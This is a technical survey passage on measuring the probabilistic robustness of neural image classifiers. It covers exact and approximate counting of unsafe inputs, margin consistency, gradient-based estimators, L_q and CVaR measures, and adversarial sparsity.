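Marzari and colleagues prove that this counting problem is #P-complete. NP problems involve deciding whether a solution exists, when any proposed solution is quick to check, and #P problems involve counting such solutions. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in #P, including counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula. A fast algorithm for it would also let us solve every NP problem quickly, because we could tell from the count whether a solution exists.

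The proof uses an older construction that turns a logical formula into a network. Each assignment of true and false values that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one unsafe input, so counting the unsafe inputs also counts the satisfying assignments.

The exact algorithm uses a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains an unsafe point and whether it contains a safe one. If the box contains both, the algorithm splits it in two and repeats the checks on each half. In the end, every box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the algorithm adds up the volumes of the unsafe boxes to get the answer.

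The computation took between three and four hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

Marzari and colleagues therefore also developed an approximate counter, CountingProVe. It samples some unsafe points, splits the box so that about half of them fall on each side, and continues with one side chosen at random. Once the box is small enough, the exact algorithm counts the unsafe inputs in it, and CountingProVe doubles that count once for every split. The result equals the true count on average, even if the splits are uneven, because each split has a one-half chance of keeping any given unsafe input.

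A single run could still overestimate the share. CountingProVe repeats the procedure 350 times, reduces each result slightly and keeps the smallest. This is a valid lower bound with at least 99 percent probability, by Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper bound.

The intervals were between 2.4 and 4.8 percentage points wide. Computing them took about two hours for networks with five inputs, about five hours for one with ten, and about four hours for the ACAS Xu networks, which have six hidden layers of 50 units. On one of the ACAS Xu networks, the unsafe share was between 2.35 and 5.22 percent.

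Plain sampling does better here. With 26,500 evaluations, which take at most a few seconds on networks this small, it gives an interval two percentage points wide at 99 percent confidence. CountingProVe might be more useful when the share of unsafe points is too small to sample, since a verifier can find unsafe points that random sampling misses. But these tests didn't include such small shares, since every lower bound was at least 0.45 percent.

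### Boxes with unequal sides

A verifier can also prove that a single box around the input is safe, and the box need not be a cube. Li and colleagues' separate upward and downward limits produce such boxes. The fraction of the l_infinity epsilon-ball's volume that the box fills is a guaranteed lower bound on the safe share under uniform noise in that ball.

This works well with few inputs. In the earlier model that uses only one pixel, with a margin of ε/2, the pixel may move by ε in the harmless direction and ε/2 in the harmful one. The box therefore covers 75 percent of the neighbourhood, which is exactly the safe share.

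With many coordinates, even a box almost as wide as the cube fills very little of it. If a verifier certifies a width of 0.99ε in both directions for all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, the box fills only about 4 × 10^−14 of the cube, the same share as the safe core of an image with a margin of 0.99ε. Unequal widths help if only a few coordinates matter, but a box with a width of ε/2 in ten coordinates and the full ε in all the others still covers only about 0.1 percent of the cube.

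This lower bound can be far below the true value, as it is in the earlier model with equal weights on all the pixels. At a margin of ε/2, practically the whole neighbourhood is safe. The largest safe box allows every pixel to move by ε in the harmless direction and by ε/2 in the harmful one, so it covers only 0.75^3072 of the neighbourhood, or about 10^−384. A verifier would need an astronomical number of such boxes to cover a noticeable part of the neighbourhood.

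### Combining sampling with a verifier

In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) draw inputs at random from the data and measure the margin at each one with either a verifier or an attack. They also record the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the chosen label.

If none of the sampled inputs has both a confidence of at least κ and a margin below ρ, such exceptions must be rare in the data. The guarantee holds for all values of κ and ρ at once, so a user can choose them after seeing the results. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, the number of classes or the network. Blohm and colleagues' formula gives a sample size of about 6,800 inputs to show, with 99 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 percent of inputs are exceptions. If κ and ρ are each fixed at a single value in advance,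 460 inputs are enough.

This is an average over the data, but the theorem holds for any distribution, so one could instead draw the 6,800 points from the ε-ball around a single image. This would bound the share of neighbours that are not ε′-robust, for every ε′ at once.

The amount of computation then depends on how the margins are measured. Blohm and colleagues note that existing formal methods for proving robustness over all confident inputs handle only networks with a few hundred parameters. Their own approach needs only a margin at each sampled point, which attacks can supply for a large network. But the guarantee would then cover only the failures that the attack can find.

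### Absolute and relative error

For a chosen perturbation distribution, plain sampling can estimate the unsafe share to within a fixed absolute error for any network that one can run. Its guarantee requires no assumptions about the decision boundary.

Complexity theory suggests why no comparable method is known for small relative error when failures are rare. An estimate guaranteed to be within 10 percent of the true share must be zero when the share is zero and positive otherwise. Computing such an estimate would therefore settle whether any unsafe input exists, which is the NP-complete verification problem. Unless NP-complete problems have fast randomised algorithms, no fast method can give this guarantee for every network, even if the method is allowed to fail occasionally.

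This argument concerns the worst case, so the average could be easier to compute for trained networks. Splitting and gradient methods already produce plausible estimates near 10^−11 on networks with millions of parameters. But for a particular large network, there is still no way to show that the moving points have reached every unsafe region.

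## Can the average be read from the model's own outputs?

Estimating the unsafe share by sampling takes thousands of passes through the network for each image. A single pass gives a score for every label, so estimating the decision's robustness from those scores, if it works, would save a lot of computation. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this idea for the margin. Han and colleagues worked on the average, using both the scores and the gradients of the scores.

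### Margin consistency

Most image classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor turns the image x into a few hundred numbers, called features, and a final linear layer uses them to compute a score, or logit, for each label. The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest.

Because the final layer is linear, the boundaries between labels are exactly flat in the space of features. If the model chooses label i, the distance in this space to the boundary with label j is

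(score of i − score of j) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖_q

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are the final layer's weights for the two labels, and q is the dual of the norm that measures distance. If the denominator is the same for every pair of labels, the logit margin is a fixed multiple of the distance to the nearest boundary in feature space. On the networks that Ngnawé and colleagues examined, this was close enough to true that using the exact distance instead of the logit margin barely changed their results.

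A distance between features need not correspond to a distance between images, because the extractor can stretch some parts of the input space and compress others. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if both distances put inputs in the same order. With m for the input-space margin and ℓ for the logit margin, this means that for any two inputs

m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂) exactly when ℓ(x₁) ≤ ℓ(x₂)

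They prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for detecting non-robust inputs with a threshold on the logit margin, for every epsilon.

It is sufficient because we can find a threshold for any finite set of images and any epsilon. Among the non-robust images, meaning those with a margin of at most epsilon, we pick the one with the largest margin and use its logit margin as the threshold. Every other non-robust image has a margin no larger than this one's, so its logit margin is at or below the threshold. Every robust image has a larger margin, so its logit margin is above the threshold.

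The logit margin can perfectly detect non-robust images at every epsilon only if it ranks images in the same order as their distance to the decision boundary. Suppose one image has a distance of 5/255 and a logit margin of 2, while another has a distance of 9/255 and a logit margin of 1. At an epsilon of 7/255, only the first image is non-robust, but any logit-margin threshold high enough to flag it also flags the second.

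### Logit margins of trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench. They used the FAB attack to estimate the l_infinity margins of all 10,000 test images, then compared the ranking of images by these margins with the ranking by logit margins. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

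For 30 of the networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so the rankings agreed on 84 to 93 percent of pairs. The other two, both for CIFAR-10, had values of 0.28 and 0.43. They were trained with methods that try to enlarge the input-space margin directly. The network at 0.43 had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19, so a robust network is not necessarily margin-consistent.

The researchers then tried to fix the two exceptions with a learned "pseudo-margin". They trained a small five-layer network to predict an image's margin from its features, using 5,000 training images whose margins they had estimated by attack. The table compares how well the scores detect non-robust images at an epsilon of 8/255. Network A is the exception with a τ of 0.28, and network B is the one with a τ of 0.43.

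| Network and score | Kendall's τ | Chance that a non-robust image scores below a robust one | Robust images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of non-robust ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other 30, logit margin | 0.68 to 0.85 | 93 to 98% | 12 to 33% |
| A, logit margin | 0.28 | 67% | 83% |
| A, pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88% | 51% |
| B, logit margin | 0.43 | 83% | 83% |
| B, pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 94% | 33% |

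The features of the two exceptions therefore contained information about the margin that the logit margin lacked. For most networks, the logit margin works well as a first filter, and Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using it to choose which images to attack thoroughly or verify formally. They also estimated a network's robust accuracy on the whole test set quite precisely by attacking only 500 images to set the threshold.

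The pattern held for other norms and datasets, with τ between 0.66 and 0.80 for ten CIFAR-10 networks tested in l_2, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for five ImageNet networks tested in l_infinity on 1,000 images each. All of these margins are distances found by an attack on ordinary test images. Ngnawé and colleagues left for future research both images from other distributions and images that an attacker designs to fool the detector. They also warn that very long training could destroy the property, because the features of a class's images then tend to collapse towards a single point.

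They suggest that margin consistency arises because the feature extractor may preserve distances, up to a constant factor, at least in directions perpendicular to the decision boundary. The nearest boundary point in input space would then correspond to the nearest one in feature space. This would explain a link with the margin, which depends on the shortest path to the boundary. It would not explain a link with the unsafe share, which depends on every direction, because the extractor cannot preserve distances in all of them. A ResNet-18, for example, compresses 3,072 pixel values into 512 features.

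### Why equal margins are a problem for this score

Ngnawé and colleagues compared the logit margin with the input-space margin, not with the unsafe share. Even in a perfectly margin-consistent model, the logit margin cannot distinguish two images with equal input-space margins but different unsafe shares, because their logit margins must also be equal.

Real networks are not perfectly consistent, so their outputs could carry some information about the unsafe share beyond what the distance gives. On the 30 networks, the two rankings disagree on 7 to 16 percent of pairs. The disagreements may partly reflect differences in the unsafe share, but they could also come from errors in the attack's distances or from quirks of the feature extractor. The pseudo-margin has the same limitation because it comes from a small network trained to predict margins, but one could train the same network to predict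 unsafe shares instead. Ngnawé and colleagues raise the possibility of extracting other notions of robustness from the features.

A more basic limitation is also that the scores at one point do not determine how quickly they change nearby. Suppose the chosen label's score leads by 4 at two images, but the lead shrinks by 10 per unit of distance at one and by 40 at the other. If those rates stay constant, the boundaries lie at distances of 0.4 and 0.1.

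In *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, Khazem (2026) proves a general version of this. If no lead can change by more than L per unit of l_2 distance near an image, the decision cannot change within a distance of the logit margin divided by L. Khazem's training method enlarges the logit margin and penalises changes in the model's probabilities under mild noise and blur. But Khazem acknowledges that small changes on sampled noise do not guarantee a small L, which depends on the worst direction.

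### Adding the gradient

Han and colleagues use the gradient of each lead to estimate the distance to each boundary. For a linear classifier with C labels, their method for combining several flat boundaries under Gaussian noise gives

probabilistic robustness = Φ_Σ( g₁/(σ‖u₁‖₂), …, g_(C−1)/(σ‖u_(C−1)‖₂) )

Here gⱼ is the chosen label's lead over competitor j, and uⱼ is the gradient of that lead with respect to the pixel values. Each entry is the distance to one boundary in standard deviations of the noise, and Φ_Σ is the probability that none of the correlated normal variables exceeds its entry. The correlations are the cosines of the angles between the gradients. With two labels, this reduces to the flat-boundary formula. With ten labels, software has to approximate Φ_Σ by sampling, but each sample has nine numbers instead of 3,072 and doesn't require running the network again.

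The leads of a deep network are not linear, so Han and colleagues approximate them with linear functions in two ways. The Taylor estimator uses the leads and gradients at the image itself. The minimum mean squared error (MMSE) estimator averages both over several noisy copies of the image, which gives the linear function that fits the lead with the smallest mean squared error across the noisy neighbours.

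The gradient can distinguish some images that have equal l_infinity margins. The earlier one-pixel and all-pixel models had equal margins, but under Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as uniform noise in the cube, the formula gives an unsafe share of 19 percent for the one-pixel model and practically zero for the all-pixel model. The logit margin alone could not have shown this difference, because rescaling either model's weights can change its logit margin to any value without changing its decisions.

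The estimators are also fast. Han and colleagues timed them on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet18 on one graphics processor.

| Method | Noisy copies per image | One at a time | In batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10,000 | 19 min 56 s | 35 s |
| Taylor estimator | none | 2 s | under 1 s |
| MMSE estimator | 5 | 6 s | 2 s |

When inputs are processed one at a time, the Taylor estimator is about 600 times faster than plain sampling and the MMSE estimator is about 200 times faster. The paper's text gives speed-ups of 35 and 17, which match the batched times. These figures are more realistic, because graphics processors normally process inputs in batches. At the batched speed, plain sampling would take about two hours for all 10,000 test images, and the MMSE estimator would take about seven minutes.

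Han and colleagues checked the estimators against plain sampling with 10,000 noisy copies per image. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet18, the MMSE estimator came closest, followed by the Taylor estimator. Both were more accurate at low noise levels. The MMSE estimator stayed accurate at higher noise levels on networks trained with a penalty on large gradients, which makes them more robust.

This comparison has two weaknesses. A sample of 10,000 can't reliably measure unsafe shares much below one in a thousand, so the estimators' predictions for rarer failures remain unchecked. The test images also differ in their distance to the boundary, so an estimator could do well by tracking only that distance.

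### Where curvature defeats a linear approximation

The Taylor estimator misses differences between neighbourhoods that are caused by curvature. In the earlier example of a spherical boundary, the unsafe share at the same margin was 3.7 percent if the boundary bent towards the image and 0.009 percent if it bent away. If the lead is a quadratic function with such a boundary, its value and gradient at the image are the same in both cases, so the Taylor estimator gives 0.28 percent for both.

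The MMSE estimator is much more accurate here. In high dimensions, noise moves the image by nearly the same distance every time, so a boundary that bends towards the image reduces the lead by almost the same amount in every noisy copy. The average lead includes this reduction, so with enough copies the estimator gives the correct shares.

Five noisy copies are too few to estimate the unsafe share reliably. The noise in each copy moves the image towards or away from the boundary, and averaging over five copies leaves a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations of the noise. For the image with an unsafe share of 3.7 percent, typical estimates would range from 1.3 to 9 percent. Han and colleagues found that the estimator converges with about five copies, but they used 500 in their accuracy tests. Adding each noise pattern to the image once and subtracting it once would remove most of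 this error.

Averaging works less well if the curvature is concentrated in a few directions. Suppose a boundary lies three standard deviations of the noise from an image and is flat except in six directions. In those six, it bends towards the image as sharply as it can without coming closer than that. The true unsafe share is 4.5 percent, but the Taylor estimator gives 0.13 percent and the MMSE estimator 2.3 percent. The effect of the bend now varies a lot from one noisy copy to another, and a linear function can capture only its average.

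Han and colleagues derive error bounds for quadratic leads. With two labels, the reasoning is short. Let d be the number of pixel values, u the gradient at the image and λ_max the largest eigenvalue of the quadratic part, which measures its strongest curvature. The noise has a squared length of about dσ², so the quadratic part changes the lead by at most about λ_max dσ². The linear part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖u‖₂, and a normal density is never higher than 0.4 divided by its standard deviation. The Taylor estimator's error is therefore at most about

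0.4 · σ d λ_max / ‖u‖₂

For the MMSE estimator, the difference between the largest and the mean eigenvalue replaces λ_max. This difference is close to zero for the sphere, which has nearly the same curvature in every direction.

The published bounds are smaller by a factor of √d because the proof scales down the noise to keep its total length fixed but doesn't scale down its component towards the boundary. They also multiply the terms for the competing labels, so one exactly flat boundary would reduce the whole bound to zero even if the others were strongly curved. Adding the terms avoids this. The corrected bound is loose, though. For the sphere that bends towards the image, it allows an error of 40 percentage points, while the actual error is 3.4.

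So the linear approximations are most reliable on networks with nearly flat boundaries, where curvature causes little inequality between neighbourhoods anyway. They are still useful there because they account for several boundaries and the angles between them, which the margin ignores. Both estimators will miss a small unsafe pocket that barely affects the leads at the image or at the sampled copies.

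### Softmax confidence

The simplest score to use would be the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the chosen label. Networks usually compute this with the softmax function, which one can write in terms of the leads:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gⱼ))

Han and colleagues show that this expression resembles their own estimator, which avoids the slow calculation of Φ_Σ by using the same expression with each lead divided by σ‖uⱼ‖₂. Softmax omits this division, so it ignores both the noise level and how steeply each lead falls.

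With two labels, the two images with a lead of 4 both have a confidence of 98.2 percent. But under noise with σ = 0.1, their boundaries are four and one standard deviations away, so their unsafe shares are 0.003 percent and 16 percent.

Han and colleagues found no strong correlation between confidence and probabilistic robustness in ResNet18 networks trained normally on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The correlation grew as the gradient penalty made the networks more robust, but they still called it "mild". They concluded that confidence is a poor estimator of average-case robustness.

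Another of their experiments is weaker evidence. They trained a small classifier to tell the CIFAR-10 images with the highest probabilistic robustness from those with the lowest, and it was right 92 percent of the time. The same kind of classifier was right only 58 percent of the time at telling high-confidence images from low-confidence ones. These results show how visible each property is in the image, not how well confidence predicts the effect of noise, and the CIFAR-10 test set had only about 50 images.

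These findings seem to conflict with the success of the logit margin, because confidence and the logit margin rank images in almost the same order, and in exactly the same order when there are only two labels. But the two teams studied different networks and different targets. Adversarial training may make the logit margin fall at similar rates around different images, so that dividing by the gradient would matter less. The stronger correlation on the more regularised networks fits this explanation. Neither team measured both the distance to the boundary and the average on the same networks, so it is unclear how well the logit margin predicts the unsafe share on networks where it predicts the distance.

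### A test at equal margins

Researchers could settle this by grouping images with nearly the same input-space margin, measuring each image's unsafe share under the same noise, and checking whether any easily computed score predicts the differences within a group. The candidates include the logit margin, the confidence, the two linear estimators and a small network trained on the features.

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published such a test, although several teams have built on related ideas. Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, apply margin consistency to microscope slides of lung tumours. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation, but these measure agreement between features and logits. This is a weaker result than a correlation with input-space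 distances, because the logits are a linear function of the features.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* comes closer to predicting an average. It replaces the certificate from randomised smoothing with a score that is quick to compute, such as the confidence, and approves an input if the score exceeds a threshold. For ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and an l_2 radius of 0.14, the score exceeded the threshold for 56 percent of images, while smoothing certified 70 percent. With this score, the certification step took one pass through the network instead of 1,950, although choosing the label still took 50.

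A certificate at this radius requires the winning label to get at least 61 percent of the noisy votes, according to the formula for the certified radius. The low-compute score in effect predicts whether this share, an average over the noise, reaches 61 percent. But its guarantee covers only the rate of false approvals over all inputs, which the method kept below 5 percent, so the score can still be wrong about particular kinds of images. An approval also doesn't show whether an image got 70 percent of the votes or 99 percent.

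Computing time is not the main obstacle to a matched test. Sampling 10,000 noisy copies of every CIFAR-10 test image would take about two hours at the batched speed in the table, and Ngnawé and colleagues have already estimated margins for these images on 19 networks.

A more serious difficulty is that attacks can overestimate margins. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies 1.8 standard deviations of the noise from an image, but the attack reports 2.0. The unsafe share is then 3.6 percent, not the 2.3 percent expected at the reported margin. A logit margin that tracks the true distance would be lower for this image than for others in the group, so it would seem to predict the extra unsafe share when it had only corrected the attack's error. Researchers could check for this by repeating the test with stronger attacks, or on networks small enough to compute exact margins.

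The noise also has to be strong enough to cause failures. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) changed only 0.4 percent of the adversarially trained network's correct decisions in PRBench. At that level, most images would show no failures in 10,000 draws, and observing failures on them would require stronger noise or the splitting methods.

The choice of norm affects what a positive result would mean. At equal l_infinity margins, the gradient should predict some of the variation in the unsafe share even if every boundary is flat, whereas at equal l_2 margins a score could predict it only if it reflected curvature, other boundaries or pockets. If the unsafe shares within an l_2 group were almost equal, every score would fail the test, but only because the margin already determined the average on that network.

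## Are there measures between the average and the worst case?

A network can have high average accuracy under random perturbations even though an attacker succeeds nearly every time. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly labelled 93.8 percent of randomly perturbed test images, with noise of up to 8/255 on each pixel value. Accuracy fell to 0.7 percent when an attack searched the same l_infinity balls.

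Worst-case accuracy, by contrast, doesn't measure how common harmful changes are. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) describes a hypothetical defence that removes 99 percent of the harmful changes around every image. A good attack still finds one of the remaining 1 percent, so robust accuracy stays at zero.

Several measures lie between the average and the worst case. Some average over random changes but give rare failures more weight, while others let an attacker search only part of the ball.

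### Giving high losses more weight

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, raise the loss to a power q before averaging it, then take the q-th root:

‖L‖_q = (E[L(x + δ, y)^q])^(1/q)

This is the L_q norm of the loss over the neighbourhood. The exponent q is independent of the norm used to measure the size of a change. At q = 1, the formula gives the mean loss. As q grows, the highest losses dominate, and for a continuous loss the value approaches the highest loss in the neighbourhood.

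In the earlier example, the model misclassified the first image at a tenth of its neighbours and the second at none, yet the first had the lower mean loss, 0.47 against 0.51. At q = 2, the first image's value rises to 1.46 and the second's stays at 0.51, so the ranking reverses.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one, the measure is p^(1/q) when a share p of the neighbourhood is unsafe. A share of one in a million gives 10^−6 at q = 1, 0.25 at q = 10 and 0.87 at q = 100. With this loss, changing q never changes which of two inputs ranks higher, because a larger unsafe share gives a larger value at every q.

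The choice of q can change how two networks rank. Suppose that on one network, 1 percent of every image's neighbourhood is unsafe. On another, 1 percent of the images have entirely unsafe neighbourhoods and the rest have entirely safe ones. Both networks average 1 percent at q = 1. At q = 10, the first averages 63 percent and the second still averages 1 percent. An attacker would succeed on every image of the first network and on 1 percent of the images of the second, so a high q brings the average closer to the worst case.

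How high q must be to approach the worst case depends on the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image with a single flat boundary at l_2 distance ε/2, the unsafe share under uniform noise is about 10^−194, which gives a value of 0.01 at q = 100 and 0.64 at q = 1,000. An exponent that nearly reproduces the worst case in a few dimensions may therefore give a value close to zero for images.

### Estimating the L_q norm

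Plain sampling tends to miss rare failures, which matters much more when q is large. If one millionth of the neighbourhood is unsafe and the sample misses it, the error is 10^−6 at q = 1 but 0.87 at q = 100.

Rice and colleagues use path sampling instead. For each t between 0 and q, they define a distribution whose density is proportional to the original noise density times L^t. At t = 0 this is the original noise, and as t grows, more of the samples fall where the loss is high. Let z(t) = E[L^t]. The derivative of log z(t) is E[L^t log L] / E[L^t], which is the mean of log L under the distribution for t. Since z(0) = 1, integrating this mean from 0 to q and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the L_q norm.

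The estimate is therefore simple to compute by drawing samples while t rises in equal steps from 0 to q and taking the geometric mean of their losses. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the gradient-based method described earlier, moves the samples, which bounce off the edge of the ball. This estimate doesn't work for the 0/1 loss, because a single safe sample would make the geometric mean zero. For that loss, one can estimate the unsafe share of the ball by multilevel splitting and take its q-th root.

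For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network and an l_infinity ball of radius 0.03, the norm estimated by path sampling rose from 0.45 at q = 1 to 2.72 at q = 100 and 4.99 at q = 1,000. Plain sampling with the same number of steps gave 1.22 at q = 1,000. Rice and colleagues treat the higher estimates as more accurate, which is reasonable because plain sampling underestimates the norm on average. However, path sampling with 50 samples could err in either direction.

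Even at q = 1,000, the estimate is far below the average loss of 18.1 that an attack found. High losses must therefore be extremely rare in these balls. For an image with an L_q norm of 4.99 at q = 1,000, points with a loss above 10 fill less than 10^−301 of the ball, by Markov's inequality.

The gap was much smaller for flips, rotations, changes of scale and crops. Rice and colleagues estimated a norm of 4.89 at q = 1,000 for a normally trained network, and the highest losses they found averaged 5.63. These changes have only a few parameters, so settings close to the worst one are much less rare.

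Training on the L_q norm is harder because every update needs many samples. Rice and colleagues managed it on MNIST, but they found CIFAR-10 more difficult and left open how best to estimate the norm during training.

### Allowing a fraction of failures

Robey and colleagues object that q has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting network, which makes q hard to choose and interpret. They make the same objection to t, which plays a similar role in the soft maximum (1/t) log E[exp(tL)]. They add that the gradient of the soft maximum becomes unstable during training when t is large.

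Their own parameter, ρ, is the fraction of random changes that may fail. With the 0/1 loss, an image passes if the model gives the wrong label to at most a fraction ρ of its neighbours. For other losses, they use the smallest number u for which

P[L(x + δ, y) > u] ≤ ρ

This u is a quantile of the loss. With ρ = 1 percent, the loss exceeds u for at most 1 percent of the random changes. With ρ = 0, u is the highest loss, ignoring any that occur with zero probability. With ρ = ½, u is the median, which can differ from the average. If a tenth of the neighbours are unsafe, the mean 0/1 loss is 0.1 and the median is 0. Robey and colleagues state that ρ = ½ gives the average if the noise is symmetric, but symmetric noise doesn't make the losses symmetric.

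The quantile is easy to interpret but crude. With ρ = 1 percent, an image with an unsafe share of 0.9 percent passes, but one with a share of 1.1 percent fails, just as one with a share of 100 percent does. Estimating the share from samples adds error. Robey and colleagues drew 100 random changes per MNIST image for this measure, so an image passes at ρ = 1 percent if at most one of them fails. An image whose true unsafe share is 2 percent would pass about 40 percent of the time.

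For training, they replace the quantile with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. It is the mean loss over the worst fraction ρ of the changes, and one can compute it as

CVaR = minimum over a of { a + E[max(L − a, 0)] / ρ }

The best value of a is the quantile, and the other term adds the average amount by which the worst losses exceed that quantile. The CVaR is never below the quantile and is easier to minimise. The training algorithm draws 20 random changes of each image, adjusts a over several steps, and updates the network using only those changes whose loss is above a.

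*It begins with a boundary* (2023) proves that, with the 0/1 loss, an unsafe share of p has a CVaR of min(p/ρ, 1). This is the ordinary average divided by ρ and capped at 1. The table compares the measures for this loss, with ρ = 0.1 percent.

| Unsafe share | L_q norm, q = 10 | L_q norm, q = 100 | Quantile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^−6 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.001 |
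| 10^−12 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0 | 10^−9 |

All four columns are functions of the unsafe share, so for a single input with the 0/1 loss they add no information about the neighbourhood beyond the plain average.

The quantile can be low even when the model misclassifies the original image. If the model misclassified every point within 0.99ε of a CIFAR-10 image and no other point in the ball, the unsafe share would be about 4 × 10^−14, and the image would pass for any practical ρ. *It begins with a boundary* proposes a training objective that avoids this by taking the larger of the loss on the original image and the quantile (or the CVaR in place of the quantile).

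### Small fractions and high dimensions

It might seem that a very small ρ would almost guarantee worst-case robustness, but in high dimensions it doesn't. Robey and colleagues calculate how far a single flat boundary must be from an input to cut off a fraction ρ of an l_2 ball in d dimensions. The distance is approximately

(ε/√d) Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)

For a CIFAR-10 image, the required distance to the decision boundary is 0.042ε if 99 percent of the ball must be safe, and 0.086ε if all but one part in a million must be. Full robustness requires a distance of ε. To require even half that distance, we would have to set ρ, the fraction of the ball allowed to be unsafe, to about 10^−194.

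Robey and colleagues use the formula to argue that probabilistic robustness reduces accuracy only slightly. They study two classes whose inputs are normally distributed, separated by a linear classifier. For any fixed ρ between 0 and ½, the lowest achievable error under their requirement exceeds the lowest ordinary error by a gap that shrinks like 1/√d. Under the worst-case requirement, the gap does not vanish. But the gap shrinks under the probabilistic requirement because the required margin shrinks, so the same result shows that the requirement gives little protection against an attacker.

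In practice, ρ was also harder to interpret than its definition suggests. Robey and colleagues chose the training value by cross-validation from a list ranging from 0.01 to 4, and larger values tended to give better probabilistic robustness. They suspect that training is unstable when ρ is small. When ρ is above 1, it can't be a fraction of the changes, and the CVaR formula has no minimum because lowering a always lowers the total. Once a is below every loss, the updates only reduce the average loss.

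### Restricting the attacker's search

Olivier and Raj's measure, adversarial sparsity, depends on more than the unsafe share. They restrict an attacker to a small region around a randomly chosen change, then enlarge the region until it contains a change that alters the decision. Sparsity is the expected size of the region when this happens, so a high value means that successful changes are hard to find.

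Sparsity is defined using only changes that use the whole budget. In l_2, these lie on the surface of the epsilon-ball. The attacker gets a random direction u and may use any change whose angle with u is at most α. Sparsity is the average, over random u, of the smallest α, in radians, that lets the attack succeed.

In l_infinity, every coordinate moves by exactly ε up or down, so the permitted changes are the corners of a cube. The attacker starts from a random corner and gains control of the coordinates in random order. The sparsity is the average number of coordinates the attacker must control before some choice of their signs changes the decision.

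Olivier and Raj estimate the angle for one direction u by binary search. They start with the interval from 0 to π and attack within the angle at its midpoint, then try smaller angles if the attack succeeds and larger ones if it fails. The attack is a version of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image to raise the loss and then moves the change back into the permitted region. Here, that second step corrects both the length of the change and its angle with u. The l_infinity version resets the fixed coordinates to their starting values.

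With 100 directions, 10 search steps and 20 attack iterations, this takes 20,000 gradient steps per image, or a few seconds for a ResNet-18 on one graphics processor. As with the margin, a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, so the estimates tend to be too high.

### Sparsity and the number of unsafe changes

Olivier and Raj relate l_infinity sparsity to the number of successful corners, k. With n coordinates, the cube has 2^n corners, and an attacker who can reset m coordinates can reach 2^m of them. If the successful corners are scattered uniformly at random, the attacker can expect to reach k × 2^(m−n) of them. This equals one when

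m = n − log₂ k

They prove that the expected sparsity is at least a quarter of this value and at most about 1.6 above it. For n = 3,072, a sparsity of 56.8 would mean that a fraction of about 10^−17 of the corners is unsafe.

The formula depends on the scattering assumption, which ordinary boundaries violate. Olivier and Raj give the example of a model that fails whenever one particular pixel moves in one direction. Half of the corners are unsafe, so the formula gives a sparsity of about 1. The actual sparsity is zero for half of the starting corners, but from the others the attacker has to go through the random order until that pixel comes up, so the average over all starting corners is 768.

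The earlier model with equal weights on all pixels and the one-pixel model both have a margin of ε/2. The equal-weights model has a sparsity of about 1,536, and the two models' sparsities differ by a factor of two. The unsafe share of the corners is about 10^−176 for the equal-weights model and one half for the one-pixel model.

In l_2, sparsity sets an upper limit on the unsafe share without any assumption about scattering. This follows from the spherical isoperimetric inequality: among all regions that cover a given share of a sphere, a round cap leaves typical directions farthest away. If a CIFAR-10 image has a true sparsity of 0.18, less than 10^−18 of the ball's surface is unsafe. Sparsity gives no useful lower limit. A single unsafe point has no volume, yet it gives a sparsity of about π/2 (1.57) because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to it.

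### What sparsity adds to the margin

For a single flat boundary, l_2 sparsity is almost a restatement of the margin. If the boundary lies at distance r, the unsafe part of the surface is a cap around the direction of the shortest path. The cap extends to an angle of arccos(r/ε) from that direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the shortest path, so its angle to the edge of the cap is

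sparsity ≈ π/2 − arccos(r/ε) = arcsin(r/ε)

An image with a margin of ε/2 has a sparsity of about 0.52 radians, or 30 degrees, if the boundary is flat. Two images with equal margins and flat boundaries have equal sparsities, so sparsity provides information beyond the margin only if the boundary isn't flat.

Sparsity can add a lot when the boundary is not flat. Suppose another image has the same margin, but its unsafe region is a cone-shaped spike that covers a 10-degree cap on the ball's surface. Its sparsity is 80 degrees, or 1.40 radians. Random sampling could not distinguish these two images, because their unsafe shares are about 10^−194 and less than 10^−2300.

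Olivier and Raj found that the angle varied little between directions, with a standard deviation below 0.022. This doesn't show that the boundaries are flat. Turning u by some angle changes its distance to the nearest unsafe direction by at most that angle, and in 3,072 dimensions this alone limits the standard deviation to about 0.018 for a boundary of any shape. The small excess must come from the attack and the search. (The resulting 95 percent margin of error with 100 directions is about ±0.004, not the ±0.002 that they give.)

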